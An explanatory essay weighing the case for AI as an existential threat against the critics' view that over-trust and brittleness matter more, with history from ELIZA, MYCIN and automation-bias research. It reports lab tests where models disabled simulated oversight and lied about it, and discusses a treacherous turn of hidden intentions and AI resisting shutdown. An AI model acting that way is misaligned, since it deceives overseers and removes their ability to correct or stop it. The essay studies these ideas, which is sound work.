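# Arguments against treating AI as an existential threat, and the case that over-trust and brittleness matter more

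## What the two sides disagree about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or make people permanently lose control of their future. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good each voiced a version of this worry in the early decades of computing, as Kasirzadeh (2024) recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics answer that the danger is overstated. Many of them add that a more ordinary danger matters more, namely that people rely on AI systems that usually work well but sometimes fail without warning. The two sides disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will behave, and how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

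### The main terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, unrecoverable collapse of humanity's prospects. Possible sources include a supervolcanic eruption and a hostile superintelligent machine. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity could survive and recover from, such as a pandemic worse than covid-19 that terrorists start with a chatbot's help. Writers on both sides blur the two. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a leading proponent of the extinction concern, has used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. The difference matters because showing that AI could kill millions of people doesn't show that it could kill everyone.

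Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. A system that outdid the best people at science, engineering, strategy and persuasion would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it excels only at chess.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its designers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives a small example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

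Over-trust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. For example, a programmer might accept code from a language model that contains a security hole, despite knowing enough to catch it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, stresses that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. One cause of over-trust is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

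A brittle system performs well under familiar conditions but fails abruptly when they change. Tech Policy Press' *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* describes a self-driving Tesla that would have run into a person holding a temporary stop sign if nobody had been monitoring the car. Its training had included pictures of people and of stop signs, but none of people carrying stop signs. The car failed to make sense of an unfamiliar scene, whereas the coin-collecting agent acted competently in unfamiliar conditions but pursued the wrong goal. Critics tend to worry about failures like the car's, while proponents tend to worry about failures like the agent's in far more capable systems.

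### The argument for extinction

The standard argument, which Swoboda and colleagues lay out step by step, has four premises.

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so a powerful system may well end up with a goal that conflicts with theirs.
2. Most goals reward self-preservation and the acquisition of resources, so systems with very different goals will tend to pursue both.
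3. Capability may rise fast, because AI systems that can improve AI would speed up their own improvement.
4. People could not correct or switch off a system far more capable than they are that acted to prevent it.

If all four hold, humanity could lose control to a system whose goals leave no room for it.

The usual illustration of the difficulty with goals is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell offers a modern version, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person to run more trials. Such stories involve no malice and rest on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go together with any final goal, good or bad.

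The idea that survival and resources help achieve most goals is called instrumental convergence. A final goal is what an agent ultimately wants, and an instrumental goal is one that helps achieve it. A system that no longer exists cannot make paperclips or cure cancer, so staying in operation is useful for nearly every final goal. Gathering resources, improving its own abilities and keeping its goal from being altered are useful for the same reason. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people to stop them from switching it off and uses their bodies as raw material.

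In 1965, Good called the rapid rise in capability an "intelligence explosion"; the usual term for the mechanism is recursive self-improvement. Not every version of the argument depends on it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts less weight on a sudden leap and more on the behaviour of capable, planning systems that seek power. Carlsmith compares such a system with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or outwit the people trying to contain it, whereas an agent with a conflicting goal might do both.

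Such an agent could kill everyone as a side effect of remaking the planet for its own purposes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that human life depends on many physical, chemical and biological conditions, and that most possible states of the Earth do not meet them.

Carlsmith breaks the case for AI as an existential threat into six steps and gives each a rough probability, conditional on the earlier steps. Multiplying them gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The probabilities are personal judgements about loosely defined events, and Carlsmith calls them highly unstable. They are mainly useful for showing which steps a reader who gets a different answer disagrees with.

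### Extinction by human misuse

Extinction could also come from people who use AI to kill deliberately. An AI system might help a small group design and make a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. Researchers have already shown that a system built to find medicines could, with little change, propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort extinction scenarios by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. When people intend the killing, the AI needs neither goals of its own nor superintelligence. Objections to the four premises above therefore do not show that misuse is harmless, nor does evidence that AI helps with weapons show that AI systems will seek power.

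### What the critics claim

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2026), reduce the extinction argument to two claims: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to think one of these is false. The authors see four main ways that could happen: scientific barriers could stop progress, humanity could ban the research, the systems could have goals that keep them from doing harm, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each safeguard had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. Those odds are only an illustration, but they show why the authors think sceptics should explain how humanity would survive, not just list doubts.

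The critics' case covers some of this ground and some that the two statements leave out. It divides into four claims:

1. Systems capable of ending humanity are far off or impossible.
2. Extinction would not follow even if such systems came.
3. The evidence for the danger is too weak to guide policy.
4. People's present reliance on unreliable systems deserves priority.

Some doubts about whether superintelligent systems can exist are conceptual. Intelligence may be a bundle of abilities, such as learning, language and planning, rather than a single quantity that a machine could have vastly more of. Cappelen and colleagues respond to this objection with Bostrom's example of a mind that has the same thoughts as a human being but computes a trillion times faster. They add that millions of human-level systems, placed in charge of the economy and of weapons, could be enough of a threat. Other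 doubts are about whether current methods can produce them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning ability across the whole range of human tasks. The question covered only that route, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect general intelligence soon by another.

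The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most detailed defence of the claim that extinction would not follow. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent will therefore seize power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the second claim does not follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because he also cares about fairness and the welfare of others. The extinction argument also requires an agent to want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and an agent that wants some power may not want that much.

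Some proponents have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simplified model of decision-making, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour staying switched on. Shutdown is a single state, while staying on leaves many states within reach, and one of those will usually be worth more. Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. The same counting method then predicts that most agents will enter the network. Either this gives engineers an easy remedy for dangerous agents, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the harmless states are much alike, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

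This is a strong objection to the theorem as a proof of danger, but it leaves open what actual training produces. Thorstad argues that language models understand human values well enough to avoid the crude errors in the Midas stories, and reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rejected a suggestion to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a chatbot's answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent will do in the middle of a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about it. The settings were contrived, and the report judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities to escape human control. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is similarly sceptical of the premise that people could not switch off an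 advanced system. It argues that the usefulness of self-preservation does not establish this premise without strong further assumptions, and that the experiments so far fall well short of establishing it.

A critic can object to the evidence without holding any view on whether extinction is likely. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's position that claims without testable hypotheses are not science and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. Thorstad makes the milder demand that the strength of the argument match the level of political concern. Proponents can grant much of this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the theoretical case for power-seeking as relatively strong and the empirical evidence as weak. The two sides still disagree about how to act on such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*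 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The argument for prioritizing present overreliance on AI starts from harms that have already happened. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries from 2015 to 2025 in a public database of AI incidents, and found that reports involving overreliance had increased as AI spread. These counts depend on who reports incidents, so they are better evidence that the problem is real and recurring than of how large it is. Some critics go further and make a claim about the debate itself, that talk of extinction actively distracts from such harms.

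### Accepting one claim without the others

The four claims often appear together, but a person can accept some without the others. In its July 2025 commentary, Brookings called superintelligence remote and other AI harms more urgent. It also granted that building such a system before solving misalignment would be extremely risky, which amounts to rejecting the claim that extinction would not follow. Part of its reasoning was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Results from 2026 have made that statement outdated, so a reader who had accepted the commentary's reasoning would now have to expect the danger sooner and reconsider which harms are most urgent. Thorstad's objections concern how agents behave and what has been shown about their behavior, so faster progress does not by itself weaken them.

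The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus combined the claims differently. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in spring 2023, he doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence and worried instead about "mediocre AI", unreliable systems that are widely deployed and connected to everything. He still signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments, and wrote that the choice between present and future risks was not "either/or". A few months later, in an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2023), he said he was not much concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough, but he still thought people had too little control over the systems they were building.

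Over-trust can also contribute to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument depends on people deploying misaligned systems because they look good enough to use, and misplaced confidence would make that easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers, from a passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. In one scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, politicians promise to approve AI systems' advice without question, and humanity later dies out though no one meant to kill it.

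Kasirzadeh generalizes this into the hypothesis that smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and economic disruption, could accumulate and weaken institutions until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse. The hypothesis rests on a thought experiment set in 2040 and an analogy with climate change, so a critic may fairly ask why societies would not notice and recover along the way. But it is coherent, and if it is right, a hospital or ministry that learns to check its AI systems properly also reduces existential risk. The two concerns do compete for money, researchers' time and legislators' attention.

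## Over-trust and brittleness before deep learning, 1966 to 1997

Researchers were studying over-trust and brittleness decades before deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, which underlies today's AI. Computer scientists noticed both in programs that followed hand-written rules. Psychologists studied what happened to plant operators and pilots once machines did most of their work. The early programs were simple enough for their programmers to explain completely, so it is easy to see how much more people trusted them than their abilities justified.

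### ELIZA and the people who confided in it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research on how people and machines converse, though many people now call it the first chatbot. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the computer typed a reply.

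In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) fully explained how the program worked, hoping to strip it of its magic. ELIZA scanned each sentence for a keyword. One rule attached to that keyword split the sentence into parts, and another combined some of those parts with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". The rule worked equally well with any other verb because the program didn't use the verb's meaning. When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

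The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who follows Carl Rogers's approach and mostly turns patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem ignorant without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The user therefore supplied the knowledge and insight that the program lacked.

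Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* paper reports that some users were very hard to convince that they had not been talking to a person. It adds that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that "a certain danger lurks there" if a program can so easily seem to have judgement. In the most famous case, which Weizenbaum (1967) recalled in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, his secretary asked to try the program, although she had watched him work on it and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

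This is weak evidence that she thought the program understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) notes that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" whose conversation with ELIZA Weizenbaum published, and that archived versions of that conversation suggest someone tidied it before publication. In 1966 Weizenbaum proposed experiments that would make the program gradually worse to find the point at which people stopped believing in it, but his own evidence that people believed in it was anecdotal.

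Weizenbaum had better evidence for his account of how the illusion worked. DOCTOR kept a conversation going by hiding its failures to understand, and its replies quickly got worse when a user stopped playing the part of a patient. He thought a useful program should instead reveal what it did not understand. He built a later version that could do calculations. When a user gave it the radius of a ball and asked for the area, it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle and, when the user said no, as a sphere.

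By 1976, Weizenbaum was more alarmed, writing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that brief exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (reprinted by the Eliza Archaeology project). The tendency to credit a computer with more understanding than it has later became known as the ELIZA effect.

*The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes his main conclusion that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some of them right, but "ought not be given such tasks". He had warned in 1972 that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it.

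John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed the book harshly and read it as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this and cited a passage where he said he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He expected that intelligence to remain alien in some human matters, because computers do not learn about the world as people do. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that treatment by a machine would teach patients to regard themselves as objects.

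The two men disagreed about whether good results are enough, and a more capable program would not settle their disagreement. Someone can therefore object to relying on machines without assuming that AI will fail to improve. But this objection applies even to a machine that is always right, so it is different from the concern about over-trust.

### Why MYCIN could not advise on cholera

McCarthy (1984) gave one of the clearest early accounts of brittleness in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. An expert system is a program meant to capture a specialist's knowledge of one subject, usually as a large collection of rules. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

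The doctor answered MYCIN's questions about the patient's symptoms, the suspected bacteria, the site of infection and laboratory test results. Each of the program's rules paired a pattern with an action, as in this simplified example, "if the infection is in the blood and the laboratory has found bacterium X, recommend antibiotic Y". If the pattern matched the stored facts, the program carried out the action, which could add a conclusion for other rules to use, prompt another question or produce a recommendation. MYCIN also attached a measure of uncertainty to its diagnoses and could explain its reasoning, so that the doctor could decide whether to accept it.

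Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease working in the same way. But McCarthy found that if a user told it a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea that needs separate treatment.

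The reason was that the rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but included no concept of illness or death. They could match a bacterium to a drug, but could not represent that the drug was meant to keep someone alive. McCarthy called such systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually did not recognize their own limits.

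The second part of this definition matters more for safety. MYCIN's designers finished it before doctors understood the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. If a doctor entered an unfamiliar bacterium like this one, the program returned "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere. In the cholera case, it gave a confident recommendation that looked like all its others.

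McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment, and he did not claim that MYCIN would have killed anyone. He thought the program did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether to sell it to doctors. Some would have accepted selling it if someone kept its information up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy thought the answer depended partly on whether doctors could be trusted to understand the documentation.

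### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained why that person might not notice. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers often automated a process because they considered human operators unreliable, but they left operators the tasks that they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the operator's contribution could therefore become more crucial as the control system became more advanced.

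When a computer takes over a chemical process, the operator who used to run it by hand watches instead, and must step in if something goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without practice. Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas inexperienced ones tend to overshoot in both directions. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to step in because the process is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than normal.

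Operators' knowledge of a process also fades, and some operators never acquire it. Bainbridge argued that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. The first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on years of manual control, but their successors would not have that experience. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden emergency leaves no time for that.

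Bainbridge also cited laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so it is unrealistic to expect a person to catch rare faults by eye. (The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash had a job of this kind.) An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Having operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

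Even a person whose attention never lapsed would have difficulty checking a computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than people do, and then asks a person to check them. If human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear how the person can tell which ones to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. She therefore recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously, which MYCIN did not do when it gave its cholera advice.

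Her remedies included alarms, automatic shutdown where it is safe, a period of manual control in each shift, and practice on simulators. Each has limits. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down as a plant can, and a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Deliberately adding failures to keep operators alert would make them distrust the system. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the largest investment in operator training.

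*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument built on other people's studies, some of which show automation helping. In one study, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up a different part of the argument, designers' low opinion of operators. It points out that engineers treat variation in human performance as a fault to remove, although procedures and automation would rarely work without people's ability to adapt.

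In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field a vocabulary for these problems, in *Humans and Automation*. They used four terms:

- *Use* is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse* is relying on it too much, as when a pilot stops checking the instruments because the autopilot has always worked. This is close to what over-trust means here.
- *Disuse* is relying on it too little, as when a nurse ignores an alarm that has often sounded for no reason.
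- *Abuse* is a failure by designers and managers, who automate a task without considering what this does to the people who still have to work with the machine.

General warnings against machines are a poor remedy for misuse because a warning that makes people check more may also lead to disuse, by making them reject good advice. In cases of abuse, part of the responsibility lies with the company rather than the operator, since a company that gives someone an impossible monitoring job should expect failures.

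### Measuring automation bias

In research that NASA supported during the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested how often people fail to catch a machine's errors. They distinguished *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it, from *commission errors*, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. A doctor who left a cholera patient's diarrhoea untreated because MYCIN had not mentioned it would make an omission error.

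In the main experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and its instructions contradicted the instruments for six others.

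Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, or about 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, or about 65%. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

These students estimated that the aid reported about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still relied on it too much. Telling people that a system makes mistakes may therefore have little effect on how they use it.

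The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. Students with the aid got about 11 more events right on the 88 where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats every event as equally important, but in a real cockpit missing an engine fire is much worse than making a radio call late.

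Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display showed a false message of an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. The pilots wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a study by other researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

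Aviation Today gives several of the researchers' explanations. People save mental effort where they can, work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, and may treat the computer as an authority. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that adding a second person did not help, as two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This fits the difference between them, since a suspicious person can question an instruction but has no cue to check anything when the aid stays silent.

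### When better machines let more errors through

These findings suggest that improving a machine could increase the number of errors people accept from it. That number is the number of uses times the error rate times the share of errors that pass unchecked. The figures below are invented to illustrate the point.

| | Uses | Error rate | Errors made | Share passing unchecked | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
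| Weaker machine | 100 | 10% | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Better machine, used more | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Better machine, same use | 100 | 1% | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |

In the second row, the machine is ten times more accurate and people use it ten times as often, so it still makes ten errors. Accepted errors rise from 3 to 9.5 only because people have almost stopped checking. The risk in each use still falls, from 3% to just under 1%. In the third row, use stays the same, and the better machine reduces accepted errors even though almost nobody checks its work.

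The example depends on the assumption that people use machines more and check them less as the machines improve. Bainbridge's argument about attention makes the decline in checking plausible, but the aid in the Skitka experiment had only one level of reliability, so the results don't show how large the decline would be. The same arithmetic applies to over-reliance on chatbots, where the share of errors that people catch also has to be measured.

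A better machine reduces the total number of accepted errors when its error rate falls by a larger factor than the growth in use multiplied by the growth in the unchecked share. Here use grows tenfold and the unchecked share about threefold, so the error rate would have to fall by a factor of about 32, to roughly 0.3%. The unchecked share cannot exceed 100%, so once people have stopped checking altogether, any further gain in accuracy reduces accepted errors unless use grows just as fast.

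Accepted errors are also only part of the total harm, because people make mistakes without machines too. Suppose that before the better machine arrived, people did the other 900 tasks by hand and got 2% of them wrong. Those 18 errors, plus the 3 they accepted from the weaker machine, make 21, so the better machine cuts the total to 9.5. If they got only 0.5% wrong by hand, the earlier total was 7.5, and the better machine raises it to 9.5. Both comparisons treat every error as equally harmful, but a machine that makes fewer, more serious mistakes could still do more damage.

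## The computer scientists' reply to Superintelligence, 2014 to 2017

The calculation above assumes that a machine's past error rate is a guide to its future one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a good record might be almost no guide to a sufficiently capable system. The extinction argument reached a wide public through the book, and several senior computer scientists replied to it over the next three years. Most worried more about unintelligent machines than intelligent ones.

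### What the book added

Bostrom drew on older ideas about goals, resources and self-improvement, combined them into a single argument, and explained why ordinary testing might miss the danger. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes a future in which driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake. As engineers make the machines smarter, accidents become rarer, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group builds a system with general intelligence and tests it in isolation. The system behaves better as it grows more capable, so the researchers release it.

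In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a system cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals directly once nobody can stop it. The system may be hiding its intentions from the start, but it need not be. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving good advice and earning money. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more fully. This example resembles brittleness, since the system behaved well only while its options were limited.

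If an AI could behave well in order to deceive people, its good behaviour would not show whether it was safe or would cause disaster. Researchers could still test for this by looking for failed attempts at deception, because systems that learn to deceive people would probably do it badly before they did it well.

Bostrom called the task of keeping a superintelligence in check the control problem. People could limit what the system can do or shape what it wants. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, explains that he thought limits would be unreliable because a superintelligence would probably see ways of affecting the world that its builders had missed. The builders would therefore have to give it the right goals.

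*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Bill Gates recommended it, according to the Financial Times. In August 2014 Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in December Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race. That month, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) described the media as buzzing with the subject. In January 2015 AI researchers and public figures signed an open letter asking for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. In *AI Dangers* (2017), Dubhashi and Lappin complained that journalists had turned this modest request into a prophecy of doom.

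### Five nearer risks

Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had signed that letter. In *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), they judged the risk of losing control of intelligent machines to be very small and far off, but thought computer scientists should still study it. They noted that the warnings came mostly from outside computer science. The most famous warnings did, but the blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed prominent people in the field who had raised similar concerns. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted their colleagues to concentrate on five risks of relying on computers for high-stakes decisions.

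The first risk was bugs. Engineers knew how to test conventional software, such as an autopilot's, to a high standard. They had no equivalent guarantee for a system that learned its behaviour from data, or for one that met a situation its designers had not foreseen. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested adding a second process to monitor whether the first was still doing what its designers meant, and to intervene if it was not. The second risk was cyberattack. A learning system gives attackers new targets, such as the training data and the settings that determine how the system trades one aim against another.

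Dietterich and Horvitz called the third risk the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the tale of a magical servant that follows its orders too literally. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles per hour. They thought that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations on this old problem. They argued that any system that deals with people has to work out what they intend, judge whether most people would find the request reasonable, and ask when it is unsure.

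The fourth risk was the handover between human and machine, which Bainbridge had analysed three decades earlier. A pilot who has not been following a flight closely may misunderstand the situation when taking over from the autopilot. Dietterich and Horvitz hoped that AI could predict when it would need a person's help and supply the necessary information. But Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm fails applies both to this remedy and to the monitoring process they proposed for bugs.

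The fifth was economic. They thought automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between economic output per person and the median wage, and that spreading the gains would require policies from outside computer science.

None of these risks requires a superintelligent machine. Dietterich and Horvitz added that an autonomous system controlling weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules could be especially dangerous even if it were not very intelligent.

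### Whether superintelligence changes the problem in kind

An early reply on the LessWrong forum accused the two of ignoring the main point. The post, retitled *(misleading title removed)* after readers objected to its original headline, argued that superintelligence makes control qualitatively harder, and that monitoring and common sense were in any case far beyond the systems of the time. It also quoted a line that placed doomsday scenarios in the realm of science fiction, but that line came from an earlier version and does not appear in the October 2015 article.

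The car and the superintelligence both go wrong because somebody gave an incomplete instruction. When a car drives too fast, however, its makers can recall it and correct the next version. A system that can resist correction might leave them no second attempt, and one that behaves well only while it is weak would pass the tests meant to catch the mistake. The remedies that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed might therefore work for earlier systems but fail for a superintelligence, where failure would matter most.

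This answer holds only if AI capability rises faster than people can learn from their mistakes. If it rises slowly, each generation of systems gives engineers some warning about the next. Dietterich and Horvitz gave a reason to expect a slow rise.

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, a program that finds the best combination of *n* on/off settings by trying them all must check 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra setting doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more settings in the same time. If designing a better AI were a problem of this sort, each improvement would make the next one harder to find, and growth would level off. Dietterich and Horvitz said only that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what complexity theory implies about learning and reasoning. They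 acknowledged that nobody had examined the possibility formally and that self-improvement might still produce significant jumps.

The objection counts against unlimited growth, but the extinction argument needs only a system far better than people. Complexity theory does not show how close people are to the limits, and a system does not need perfect solutions to outperform people. No computer can examine every possible game of Go, yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo found moves good enough to defeat one of the world's best players.

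Researchers disagreed about how fast AI would improve once it surpassed humans. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of first outperforming them at every task. 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, and half thought this unlikely.

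### Narrow machines and the missile shield

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 2017 that the real threat came from machines that were too stupid. He thought the warnings relied on a false picture of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, that AI was gradually climbing. In his view, intelligence had many dimensions, and each AI system was very good at one thing and useless at the rest. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces on the board, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not play chess. A program that passed each task to the right specialist system would not help much, because it would not combine abilities the way people do. Bundy had seen too many waves of excitement about AI to expect general intelligence from the latest one, though he did not think it was impossible.

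Stuart Russell answered the point that intelligence has many dimensions in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people do, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. The reply rebuts the claim that no machine could be dangerously smarter than people, since a machine needs to excel only at the abilities that matter in a conflict, but it does not show that anyone will build such a machine.

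Bundy wrongly predicted that AI would stay narrow. A single model can now write software, prove new theorems and answer expert questions in many subjects.

Bundy's argument about users does not depend on that forecast. People who see a machine beat everyone at Go tend to assume that it is clever in other ways, as a human champion might be. They then trust it with problems it cannot handle. A medical program, for example, may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it cannot diagnose, much as MYCIN did with cholera. Bundy wanted designers to give each system a model of its own limits so that it could warn its users. With more general systems, people are right more often when they assume that success at one task means success at another, which may leave them less prepared for the cases where they are wrong.

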